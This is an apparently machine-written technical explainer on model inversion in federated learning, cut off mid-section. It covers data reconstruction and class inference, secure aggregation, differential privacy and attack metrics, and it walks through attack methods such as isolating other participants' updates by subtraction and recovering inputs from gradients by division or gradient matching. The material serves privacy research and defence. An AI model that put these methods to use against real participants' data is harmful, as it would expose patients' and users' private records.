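# Data reconstruction and training-class inference as model inversion attacks in federated learning

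## Federated learning and what it exposes

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many people or organisations, without collecting the data in one place. A central server sends out the current model, the participants train it on their own records, and they send back only the resulting changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind phones, whose typed messages and photos are often too private or too large to upload. Google has since used it to train next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple and Meta have built production systems, as Daly, Eichner and colleagues report in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024).

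What an attacker can see depends a good deal on the federated learning setting. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish two. In cross-device learning, there can be billions of phones or sensors, and each will probably take part only once. In cross-silo learning, there are typically 2 to 100 participants, such as hospitals or banks, and each can take part in every round.

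In federated learning, participants keep their training records and share model updates computed from them. Anyone who receives an update, or a model built from many updates, can try to use it to reconstruct particular training records or to generate synthetic records typical of a class that someone else holds.

### Three hospitals and a classifier

Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold 600, 300 and 100 chest X-rays, and want a model that sorts X-rays into the classes clear, pneumonia and tuberculosis. A radiologist has assigned each X-ray a class, called its label. Only hospital C has tuberculosis cases. The model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it outputs a probability for each class for every image.

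The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which for one image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. If the model gives a pneumonia X-ray a 25% chance of showing pneumonia, the loss is 1.39; at 90%, the loss is 0.11. The gradient has one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. To reduce the loss, training multiplies each entry by a small step size, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameter. If an entry is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the parameter falls by 0.02.

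Hospitals would rarely train on one image at a time. They average the gradients from a batch of, say, 20 X-rays. The result is still a single list with one number per parameter, but it combines information from all 20 patients.

A gradient can contain far more numbers than the data used to compute it. One of the networks that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits has 1,663,370 parameters, while a digit image in that dataset has 784 pixels, so the gradient from a single image contains about 2,100 numbers for every pixel. McMahan and colleagues note that an update can never contain more information than the raw data, and they expect it to contain much less. But they also give an example of an update that exposes private data. If a text model has separate parameters for each word, and a phone sends the total gradient over its data, the non-zero entries show exactly which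 words the user has typed.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent and colleagues describe a typical one in five steps, which for the hospitals come out like this:

1. The server selects participants. With phones it might choose among devices that are idle, charging and on free wi-fi, and take between 50 and 5,000 of them. Here it takes all three hospitals.
2. The server sends each hospital the current parameters, $w_t$, and a training program.
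3. Each hospital runs the program on its own X-rays.
4. The hospitals return their updates, and the server averages them.
5. The server applies the average to get the next shared model, $w_{t+1}$, and the cycle begins again.

A phone-scale model needs something like 500 to 10,000 such rounds, spread over one to ten days.

Step 3 leaves open how much work a participant does before it reports back. In federated stochastic gradient descent (FedSGD), each participant $k$ computes one gradient $g_k$, the average over its local data at the current model, and sends it. The server takes a single step:

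$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $n_k$ is the number of records that participant $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total over all participants in the round. The hospitals' gradients therefore have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. McMahan and colleagues define $g_k$ over all of a participant's data. Other versions, including the one in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018), use a single batch per participant per step. Readers of an attack result have to check which version the experimenters used, because it determines how many records went into the gradient.

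FedSGD needs a great many rounds, and uploads from phones are slow. Federated averaging (FedAvg) gets more out of each round by letting participants take many steps locally. Each one starts from $w_t$, splits its data into batches, and for each batch $b$ repeats

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

where $\nabla \ell(w; b)$ is the gradient of the average loss on that batch. After $E$ passes through its data it returns the parameters it has arrived at, $w^k_{t+1}$, and the server averages these:

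$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

With batches of $B$ records, participant $k$ takes $E\,n_k/B$ local steps. If the hospitals make five passes with batches of 20, A takes 150 steps, B takes 75 and C takes 25. McMahan and colleagues found that taking multiple local steps cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. FedSGD is the special case with one pass and a single batch containing the whole local dataset.

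The two methods expose different things. Under FedSGD the server holds a gradient, computed at a model that the server itself sent out. Under FedAvg it holds a difference:

$$\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t = -\eta \sum_j \nabla \ell(w^{(j)}; b_j)$$

This is a sum of many gradients, each from a different batch $b_j$ and computed at a different intermediate model $w^{(j)}$. The server has the starting and final models, but not the models in between or a record of which X-rays went into which batch.

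### What each party can see

The table sets out the views in plain federated learning, before anyone adds a protection.

| Party | Holds or receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Server | The shared model in every round; the training program and its settings, such as learning rate, batch size and number of local passes; each participant's update and record count | Images and labels; under FedAvg, the gradients of the separate local steps |
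| Participant | Its own records and update; the shared model and training program in each round that it joins | Other participants' records; their individual updates |
| User of the finished model | The model's outputs on whatever the user submits; the parameters too, if the model runs on a device that the user fully controls | The updates; the shared models from earlier rounds |

A fourth group, the engineers and analysts who run the project, may see intermediate models or the results of several training runs. Avent and colleagues treat this group's access as a design decision for each system.

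The server sees the most information in federated learning. *SoK* (2025), a review by Carletti, Foggia and colleagues of 107 publications on gradient inversion (reconstructing data from a gradient or update), found that researchers have mostly treated the server as the attacker. A passive server, which cryptographers would call "honest-but-curious", follows the protocol and analyses the updates it receives. An active server also interferes, for instance by altering the parameters of the model it sends out so that data is easier to extract from the returned updates.

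Participants can also be active, but the terminology is ambiguous. Melis and colleagues describe a participant who trains on an extra objective so that the shared model separates the features the participant wants to learn about. They call the attack active but the attacker honest-but-curious, because every message it sends is well formed and the cryptographic term doesn't restrict what a party feeds into the protocol. In what follows, an attacker who alters models, updates or training data counts as active.

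According to the table a participant never receives anyone else's update, but it can get close with two subtractions. Melis and colleagues build their attacks on this. A participant saves the shared model in two consecutive rounds. The difference between them is the combined update of everyone who took part. The participant knows its own update, so it takes that away too, and the remainder is the sum of everybody else's. With FedAvg's weights, for hospital A:

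$$(w_{t+1} - w_t) - \frac{n_A}{n}\Delta_A = \frac{n_B}{n}\Delta_B + \frac{n_C}{n}\Delta_C$$

Suppose a parameter was 0.500 before the round and 0.530 after it. Hospital A's own training moved it by 0.020, which at a weight of 0.6 accounts for 0.012 of the change. B and C together contributed the other 0.018, but A cannot tell how much came from each. B might have moved the parameter by 0.06 and C not at all, or C by 0.18 and B not at all. If B had not taken part in the round, A could have calculated C's update exactly.

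To do this arithmetic, the participant needs two consecutive models. A hospital in a cross-silo project normally has them, but a phone that joins once does not. The participant must also know its own weight in the average, which depends on the total number of records, and the server must have applied the plain average. Daly and colleagues describe a more general form of FedAvg in which the server runs the average through an optimiser. An adaptive optimiser rescales the change parameter by parameter, and the participant would have to undo that first. Even when all these conditions are met, Melis and colleagues note, the attacker may learn something about the others' data without being able to tell whose it is.

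### Generative models

An update is a list of numbers. To turn it into an image that looks like an X-ray, many attacks use a generative model, which produces new records resembling those it learned from. The most important type for class inference is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014).

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator, $G$, turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator, $D$, takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. To train them on X-rays, one repeats a short loop:

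1. Draw a batch of random lists and run them through the generator to get synthetic X-rays.
2. Feed the discriminator these images and a batch of real ones. Adjust its parameters by one gradient step, so that its output moves towards 1 on the real images and towards 0 on the synthetic ones.
3. Hold the discriminator fixed. Adjust the generator's parameters by one gradient step, in the direction that raises the discriminator's output on the synthetic images.
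4. Draw new random lists and start again.

Both steps act on the same quantity, which *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) gives in full:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is an average over real images $x$, and the second is an average over random lists $z$. Step 2 pushes the total up and step 3 pushes it down. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if the two networks could represent any function, the only solution would be for the generator to reproduce the distribution of the real data and the discriminator to output ½ for every input. Actual networks only approximate this. The generator never receives a real image. It learns about X-rays only through the discriminator's gradient, which indicates which changes to the synthetic image would raise the image's score.

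Diffusion models work differently. They learn to reverse a process that gradually turns data into noise, so they can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new record remains (Lai, Song and colleagues, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). The leading generators of images, audio and video now work this way, according to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026).

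### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Two protections recur in the literature on these attacks. Secure aggregation restricts what the server receives, and differential privacy limits how much any output can depend on the data behind it.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals to the server only the sum of the participants' updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) designed a version for phones in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*. Their design relies on the fact that FedSGD and FedAvg need only totals, not individual updates.

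In a simple example of secure aggregation, hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 3 and 7, and everyone calculates modulo 100, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 99. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number that one adds and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 40, A and C on 17, and B and C on 88. Hospital A sends 5 + 40 + 17 = 62. Hospital B sends 3 − 40 + 88 = 51. Hospital C sends 7 − 17 − 88 = −98, which is 2 modulo 100. Individually, these values look random to the server, but their sum is 115, or 15 modulo 100, which equals 5 + 3 + 7.

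Phones often drop out, and then the masks no longer cancel. So each participant splits its secrets into shares beforehand and distributes them among the others, enough of whom can later rebuild a missing participant's masks. But if the server declares B absent and B's value then arrives late, the others will give the server what it needs to unmask that value. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by having each participant add a second mask that it generates privately. For any one participant, the others will reveal shares of either the pairwise masks or the private mask, but never both. With 1,024 users and about a million parameters, each user sends 1.73 times as much data as it would for an unmasked update. A later variant, SecAgg+, pairs each participant with only a few neighbours. According to *DisAgg* (2026), this reduces the server's load from the order of $N^2$ to $N \log N$ for $N$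 participants. Under both protocols, participants still receive the same shared model as before.

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure $M$, here the training process. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that are adjacent, meaning that they differ by one unit of data. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

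$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, an outcome that has a 10% chance without the unit can have at most about a 27% chance with it. A nonzero $\delta$ raises this limit by a small amount. Because $\varepsilon$ is an exponent, the guarantee weakens quickly as it grows. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the permitted ratio between the two probabilities is nearly 3,000.

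The choice of unit is a separate one. At record level, $D$ and $D'$ differ by one training record, such as one X-ray. At participant level, they differ by everything one participant holds, which for hospital C means all 100 X-rays. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues argued for the participant level in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017), because one phone user may type the same sensitive phrase many times, and hiding any single occurrence would not be enough. On phones, a participant is usually one person. In a hospital, neither level matches a patient with four X-rays, who accounts for more than one record but much less than the hospital's whole dataset.

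McMahan and colleagues modified FedAvg to get the participant-level guarantee. Their version chooses participants at random for each round and scales down any update $\Delta$ whose length exceeds a limit $S$, multiplying it by $\min(1, S/\lVert\Delta\rVert)$, so that no participant can move the average by more than a known amount. The server then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that amount. Participants have to trust the server, since it handles their updates before adding the noise. They can avoid this by adding noise themselves before sending anything, but that puts much more noise into the total. Noise can also be combined with secure aggregation. Each participant adds a little noise, secure aggregation hides the separate updates, and the server receives only a sum in which the small amounts of noise have added up.

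## Two goals called model inversion

Researchers have used the name "model inversion" for two different goals. An attacker interested in hospital C's tuberculosis patients might want to recover a particular patient's X-ray as it appeared in the training data, or to produce a realistic image of tuberculosis, regardless of whose lungs it shows.

Data reconstruction means recovering, exactly or approximately, particular records that a participant trained on. Training-class inference, or class inference for short, means synthesising records typical of a class in someone else's training data, without recovering any particular record.

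| | Data reconstruction | Class inference |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Particular training records, such as the 20 X-rays in one batch | A record typical of a class, such as tuberculosis |
| Usual input | A gradient or update, and the model at which the participant computed it | A model that has learned the class, and the label of the class |
| Test of success | Is the output close to a record that the participant trained on? | Would a person or an independent classifier assign the output to the class? |

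In their simplest forms, both attacks are searches for an input. A class inference attacker picks a label $y$ and looks for the image $x$ to which the model, $f_w$, assigns that label with the smallest loss:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; \ell(f_w(x),\, y)$$

A data reconstruction attacker who holds a gradient $g$ looks for an image and a label that would have produced it:

$$(\hat{x}, \hat{y}) = \arg\min_{x,\,y}\; d\big(\nabla_w\, \ell(f_w(x), y),\; g\big)$$

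Here $d$ is a measure of the distance between two gradients. If the gradient comes from a batch, the attacker searches for all the images in the batch at once.

The class inference formula depends on the hospital's X-rays only through the parameters $w$, which every participant and every round have influenced. The reconstruction formula also depends on them through $g$, which comes from one specific set of records. Class inference can succeed with any image that the model confidently assigns to the target class, but to match $g$, an image has to reproduce the effect that the real X-rays had on the model.

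Three related attacks have other goals. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. In property inference, the attacker wants to learn an overall fact about the training data, such as the share of X-rays that come from women. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and wants to fill in a missing field.

### How the name spread

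The name "model inversion" started out with attribute inference. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied a model that predicts how much warfarin, a blood thinner, a patient needs. Its inputs include age, height, weight and variants of two genes. The attacker knows a patient's actual dose $y$ and some or all of the non-genetic inputs, and wants the genetic one. When only the genetic input $x_1$ is missing, the attack tries each possible value $v$ and picks

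$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_{v}\; \mathrm{err}\big(y,\, f(v, x_2, \dots, x_d)\big)\; p_1(v)$$

The term $\mathrm{err}$ is the likelihood of the actual dose given the predicted one, and $p_1(v)$ is how common the variant is. Suppose the model predicts 42, 33 and 22 mg a week for the three variants of a gene, and the patient takes 24 mg. The third prediction is closest, so the attacker will choose the third variant unless it is very rare.

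This is inversion in a fairly literal sense, since the attacker works back from the model's output to its input. With data on several thousand patients, Fredrikson and colleagues guessed the variants up to 22 percentage points more accurately than they could from the variants' frequencies alone. The attack was also about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, so the model leaked something about those patients.

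Trying every value is infeasible for a photograph with 10,304 pixels, so Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) used gradient descent instead in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. Their attacker knows a person's name and has access to a face recognition model that returns a confidence score for each name. Starting from a blank image, the attacker adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the score for that name. This produces an image of a face and, unlike the earlier attack, doesn't require any part of a record.

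Fredrikson and colleagues called this a "reconstruction attack", but they did not test whether it recovered a training photo. They had ten photos each of 40 people and trained on seven of each person's photos. They then showed online workers each recovered face next to five photos and asked which photo, if any, showed the same person. The photos of the target came from the three left out of training. For the simplest of their models, workers picked the right person up to 87% of the time when that person was among the five photos. This is good evidence that the attack recovers what someone looks like, which is class inference where each class is one person.

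*Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) brought class inference into collaborative training. The attacker is an ordinary participant who uses the shared model to train a GAN that generates images of a class another participant holds. The paper uses "model inversion" only for attacks on a finished model and presents its own attack as new. *GAMIN* (2019), however, lists it as a model inversion attack that collaborative learning makes more powerful.

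An insider sees the training as it happens, which gives it a series of models to work with, but this doesn't determine whether it is trying to reconstruct a record or infer a class. Hitaj and colleagues' attacker, the best-known one in class inference, is an insider.

Gradient attacks began separately. Zhu and colleagues first showed that an attacker could, under certain conditions, reconstruct private training data from shared gradients, and the core objective has hardly changed since, according to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025). For a while, the two kinds of attack had different names. *Handling Data Heterogeneity with Generative Replay in Collaborative Learning for Medical Imaging* (2021) uses "gradient inversion" for attacks on shared gradients and "model inversion" for attacks on the outputs of a trained model, which it credits to Fredrikson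 and colleagues. A year later, *Beyond Gradients* (Usynin, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2022) discussed "gradient-based model inversion attacks" in federated learning.

Since then the broad use has become common. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (Mazzone, Everts and colleagues, 2024) divides model inversion into two main types that match the two goals here, reconstructing actual training samples and crafting a class representative. *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into gradient inversion, generative model-based attacks and optimisation-based attacks. This division is less helpful for finding out what an attacker recovered, because "gradient inversion" describes the attacker's input and the other two names describe techniques. A gradient attack can use both techniques.

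### Two official-looking definitions

There have been attempts to standardize the terms, including a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. The taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines data reconstruction as recovering an individual's data from released aggregate information. For example, if ten patients have an average age of 50, and nine of them have an average age of 48, the tenth must be 68. The idea is older than attacks on neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* traces the research back to Dinur and Nissim, who recovered individual records from similar statistics, and adds that a study of the same risk in census data led the US Census Bureau to use differential privacy for its 2020 release. The gradient of a batch is also an aggregate, so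 gradient inversion fits the definition well.

Vassilev and colleagues discuss model inversion under the same heading, but they use the name only for attacks that reconstruct class representatives. They write that the resulting images are semantically similar to the training images, but that model inversion "cannot directly reconstruct the training data". Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) made the same distinction nine years earlier in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, and added that model inversion does not reveal whether a given record was in the training set either.

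The NIST taxonomy also includes examples of data reconstruction from a finished model, without gradients from any participant. Haim and colleagues recovered training data from the parameters of a binary classifier. Balle and colleagues recovered one record, assuming the attacker already knew all the others. An attacker with a finished model may therefore be attempting either goal, which is why the table above gives only the usual input.

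Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, took the opposite approach and put everything under one definition. To them, model inversion is simply the earliest data reconstruction attack. They define a reconstruction algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ as one that takes a target model $m$ and some extra knowledge $k$, and returns a dataset:

$$\mathcal{D}_{rec} = \mathcal{A}^k(m), \qquad |\mathcal{D}_{rec}| = |\mathcal{D}_{tar}|$$

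The extra knowledge covers whether the attacker can see inside the model or only query it, whether the attacker has data from the same or a similar distribution, and whether the setting is static or dynamic. In a static setting, the target dataset $\mathcal{D}_{tar}$ is everything the model trained on. In a dynamic setting, it is the data that directly caused a change in the model. An attack on the three hospitals' finished classifier would target all 1,000 X-rays, while an attack on hospital C's FedSGD gradient would target C's 100.

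The output must contain as many images as the target dataset, because an attacker who could submit unlimited images could include every possible combination of pixels, and so the right ones. For the same reason, Wen and colleagues let an attacker generate extra images and keep the best, but only if the selection uses no information about that dataset.

They then choose a measure $\mu$ of the distance between two datasets. The reconstruction is $\mu$-exact if

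$$\mu(\mathcal{D}_{rec}, \mathcal{D}_{tar}) = 0$$

and $(\varepsilon, \mu)$-approximate if the distance is at most $\varepsilon$. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the one in differential privacy.) Even an exact reconstruction in this sense may not be a perfect copy. If $\mu$ compares only the average brightness of two datasets, a pile of grey rectangles could be an exact reconstruction of hospital C's X-rays. Wen and colleagues point out themselves that a distance of zero is necessary for perfect reconstruction but not sufficient.

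Their definition is useful for a benchmark because it puts ten very different attacks, none of which achieved exact reconstruction, on one scale. But it ignores the attacker's goal. An attacker who wanted one convincing tuberculosis image is graded as having failed to recover 1,000 X-rays. With a large enough $\varepsilon$, the same image could count as an approximate reconstruction of a patient the attacker knows nothing about.

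The two settings also don't correspond to the two goals. Fredrikson and colleagues' face attack and Haim and colleagues' recovery of actual training records are both static. Hitaj and colleagues' attack runs while the model is changing, but it targets a class. The narrower NIST terms, together with a separate statement of what the attacker started from, are better for judging what an attack has revealed about a participant.

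### What the scores measure

Most experiments measure success with a number. In the formulas below, $x$ is a real record with $m$ pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1, and $\hat{x}$ is the attacker's output.

Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared difference between corresponding pixels, and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

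$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A closer match gives a lower MSE and a higher PSNR. An error of 0.1 in every pixel gives an MSE of 0.01 and a PSNR of 20 dB, while an error of 0.01 gives a PSNR of 40 dB. Neither score measures how the pixels fit together. Shifting a sharp X-ray sideways by a few pixels worsens its score, though a doctor could read it just as well. Conversely, a plain grey rectangle has a PSNR of 14 dB against an X-ray whose pixels have the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.2.

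The structural similarity index (SSIM) is an attempt to capture some of that structure. It compares small patches of the two images:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}} + c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_2)}$$

The $\mu$ terms are the patches' mean brightness, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_{\hat{x}}^2$ are their variances, and $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ is their covariance. The covariance is high when both patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The image's score is the average over all patches, and identical images score 1. The grey rectangle now scores badly because its covariance with anything is zero.

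SSIM still has a serious weakness for X-rays because two strangers' chests have much the same structure. A decent score against a patient's X-ray may only mean that the output looks like a chest X-ray. To show that the attack recovered this patient's X-ray, an experimenter must also score the output against X-rays that the hospital never trained on. Melis and colleagues state the general principle that the attacker must learn more about the training inputs than about other members of their classes.

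Wen and colleagues raise another problem with MSE, PSNR and SSIM. All three compare images in pairs, so the results depend on how the images are paired. If all the outputs resemble a single training record, the average score can look excellent even though the attacker has recovered only one record out of thousands.

To catch this, they match each output to its nearest record in the target dataset and count how many different records get a match. Writing $h$ for the matching, coverage is

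$$\alpha = \frac{|h(\mathcal{D}_{rec})|}{|\mathcal{D}_{tar}|}$$

Coverage is 1% if 100 outputs are all closest to the same one of hospital C's X-rays, and 100% if each output has a different nearest X-ray. But the nearest record can be very far from the output, so coverage doesn't measure quality and is meaningful only alongside a distance. In Wen and colleagues' own benchmark, the 2015 face attack covers 100% of a set of 1,000 faces with an SSIM of just 0.014.

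Fréchet Inception distance (FID) drops the pairing and compares whole collections. A standard image classifier, Inception v3, turns each image into a list of features. One then calculates the mean $\nu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features in each collection, and compares them as if both were Gaussian:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \nu_{tar} - \nu_{rec} \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma_{tar} + \Sigma_{rec} - 2\big(\Sigma_{tar}^{1/2}\, \Sigma_{rec}\, \Sigma_{tar}^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

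A lower FID is better. An attacker who submits 10,000 genuine X-rays of other patients from the same population will score close to zero without having recovered anyone's record. If the attacker instead submits 10,000 perfect copies of one training X-ray, the FID will be poor because the copies have no variety, even though that patient has lost their privacy. FID therefore suits class inference, where the attacker wants the right distribution, but is close to useless as evidence of data reconstruction.

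Classifier-judged accuracy is the other common score for class inference. The experimenter trains a separate classifier $E$ on similar data and checks how often it assigns the outputs to the intended classes:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[E(\hat{x}_j) = y_j\big]$$

An evaluation classifier's score does not measure whether the output looks like anything recognizable. Wen and colleagues produced images that resemble random noise, yet an evaluation classifier assigned them to the intended classes with over 90% confidence. Some researchers instead train a new model on the attacker's outputs and measure its accuracy. High accuracy doesn't establish a resemblance either, because Wen and colleagues also showed that synthetic images that look nothing like the training data can still train an accurate copy of the model.

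### Hard cases

The two definitions are easy to apply when a class has many varied records and it is clear whether the output matches one of them, but several other cases are harder to classify.

Suppose hospital C has only one tuberculosis X-ray. In its training data, the typical tuberculosis image is then that patient's image, so class inference and data reconstruction have the same target, but their tests for success still differ. The model had to learn only enough to tell this X-ray from clear lungs and pneumonia, so an image that maximises the tuberculosis score may exaggerate a shadow in the upper lung and blur the ribs. A classifier might still accept that image as tuberculosis, in which case class inference has succeeded and data reconstruction has failed. If the image also closely matches the patient's X-ray, both have succeeded.

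A class may also consist of ten photos of one person, as in the 2015 face experiment. An output that looks like the person will resemble all ten photos, including the three that the model never saw, so producing it is class inference. Data reconstruction would require showing that the output matches a particular training photo, with its pose and lighting, better than it matches the photos left out. The person may not care about the distinction. Hitaj and colleagues show a face from their attack beside a photo of the victim and emphasise that the generated image was not in the training set, but they still regard the leak as severe. How much can be inferred about a participant's data from such an image is a separate dispute.

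The two goals differ most when the class is broad. Melis and colleagues ran a GAN attack on a gender classifier and got generic faces for the class "female", which didn't show whether a specific woman's photo had been in the training data. An attacker who doesn't know what a broad class contains can still learn something from the attack. Hitaj and colleagues describe a class of about 6,000 horse pictures that a participant could have labelled "jj3h221f". The attacker would learn from the generated images that the class contains animals, probably horses, but nothing about any one picture.

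Suppose an attacker maximises the tuberculosis score of a finished model, and the result shows a metal plate in the left collarbone. One patient in hospital C's data has exactly this plate. If the rest of the image matches that patient's too, the outcome is data reconstruction, even though the attacker used a class inference method, because the outcome depends on what the output matches. The attacker might not realise this, as nothing in the image distinguishes a memorised plate from an invented one, but an experimenter who has the training data can check.

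Memorisation makes such an outcome possible, though it doesn't guarantee it. Wen and colleagues use a definition by Feldman, which compares models trained with and without record $i$:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})}[f(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D} \setminus i)}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the randomised training procedure. If models trained with the X-ray classify it correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so 30% of the time, its memorisation is 0.65. This measures how much the model depends on training on the record to label it correctly. A model could depend heavily on the record while storing only one small feature of it, and most of the image would then be unrecoverable.

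The last case is a gradient attack that uses a generative model. Often many different images would produce nearly the same gradient, so the attacker needs some way to choose among them. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) sets out a common solution. The attacker takes a generator $G$ that someone has trained on public images, and searches for its input $z$ instead of searching for the pixels directly:

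$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_{z}\; d\big(\nabla_w\, \ell(f_w(G(z)), \tilde{y}),\; g\big) + R(z)$$

The attacker has inferred the label $\tilde{y}$, and $R$ penalises results that the generator would be unlikely to produce. The search is much narrower because $z$ has far fewer entries than an image has pixels. Every candidate also looks like a real X-ray.

The generator fills in whatever the gradient doesn't determine. The output may show the patient's actual heart outline with somebody else's ribs, all equally sharp. This is still data reconstruction by its target and input, but it has succeeded only for the details that match the real record because of the gradient. One way to identify those details is to rerun the attack with a different patient's gradient, because any resemblance to the first patient that remains came from the generator.

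## Recovering records from a gradient

If a neural network starts with a certain kind of layer, an attacker can calculate a training record from its gradient by division. This fails when the gradient mixes several records or the network starts with another kind of layer. The attacker then has to separate the records or search for them.

### Why a gradient can contain a record

The division works on a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives every number in the input. Neuron $j$ multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_{ji}$ and adds a bias $b_j$:

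$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j$$

The loss depends on this neuron's weights and bias only through $z_j$. Let $e_j$ be the rate at which the loss changes as $z_j$ increases, known as the neuron's error signal. A small increase in the bias raises $z_j$ by the same amount, so the bias gradient is $e_j$. A small increase in the weight $w_{ji}$ raises $z_j$ by that amount times $x_i$, so the weight's gradient is $e_j x_i$. For all the weights of the neuron together:

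$$\nabla_{w_j}\ell = e_j\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = e_j$$

The weight gradient is the input multiplied by a single number, the error signal, and the bias gradient equals the error signal. If the input is (2, −1, 3) and the error signal is 0.5, the weight gradient is (1, −0.5, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the input.

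Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that an attacker can recover the input to a fully connected layer from the gradient of a single neuron in that layer, provided the neuron's error signal isn't zero. The attacker doesn't need the label, and the result holds whatever layers come before or after.

A batch spoils the division. Add a second record, (0, 4, 1), for which the same neuron has an error signal of −0.25. It contributes (0, −1, −0.25) to the weight gradient and −0.25 to the bias gradient. The totals are (1, −1.5, 1.25) and 0.25, and the division now gives (4, −6, 5), which is neither record. (Averaging instead of adding would halve both totals and leave the ratio unchanged.)

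The wrong answer still contains information about the records. It is twice the first record minus the second, and the coefficients, 2 and −1, add up to 1. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows that the coefficients add up to 1 for any batch and any neuron with a nonzero bias gradient. Another neuron, with error signals of 0.2 and 0.6, would give (0.5, 2.75, 1.5), which is a quarter of the first record plus three quarters of the second. Both answers lie on the line through the two records. With enough neurons, the attacker can find that line, but not where the records are on it. For a batch of $B$ records, the line becomes a flat space of up to $B-1$ dimensions.

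Sometimes only one record contributes to a neuron's gradients. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which outputs $z_j$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. When $z_j$ is negative for a record, small changes to the neuron's weights don't affect the loss on that record, so the error signal is zero. If $z_j$ is negative for (0, 4, 1) in the example, that record adds nothing to either gradient, and the division returns (2, −1, 3) exactly.

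Most image classifiers start with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and have fully connected layers only at the end. The division then returns the features that reach the first fully connected layer, and the attacker still has to recover the pixels from them. Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, do this by calculation. They work out the error signal at the features, pass it back through the activation function, and combine it with the convolutional layer's gradient to solve for that layer's input. They repeat this layer by layer until they reach the image, and have extended the method from single images to small batches.

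### Gradient matching

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, searched for the record instead, using the reconstruction formula given earlier with the squared distance between the two gradients as $d$. Their attacker starts with a random-noise image and a random label, and changes both step by step so that the gradient they produce moves closer to the real gradient $g$. Unlike in ordinary training, the parameters stay fixed while the data changes.

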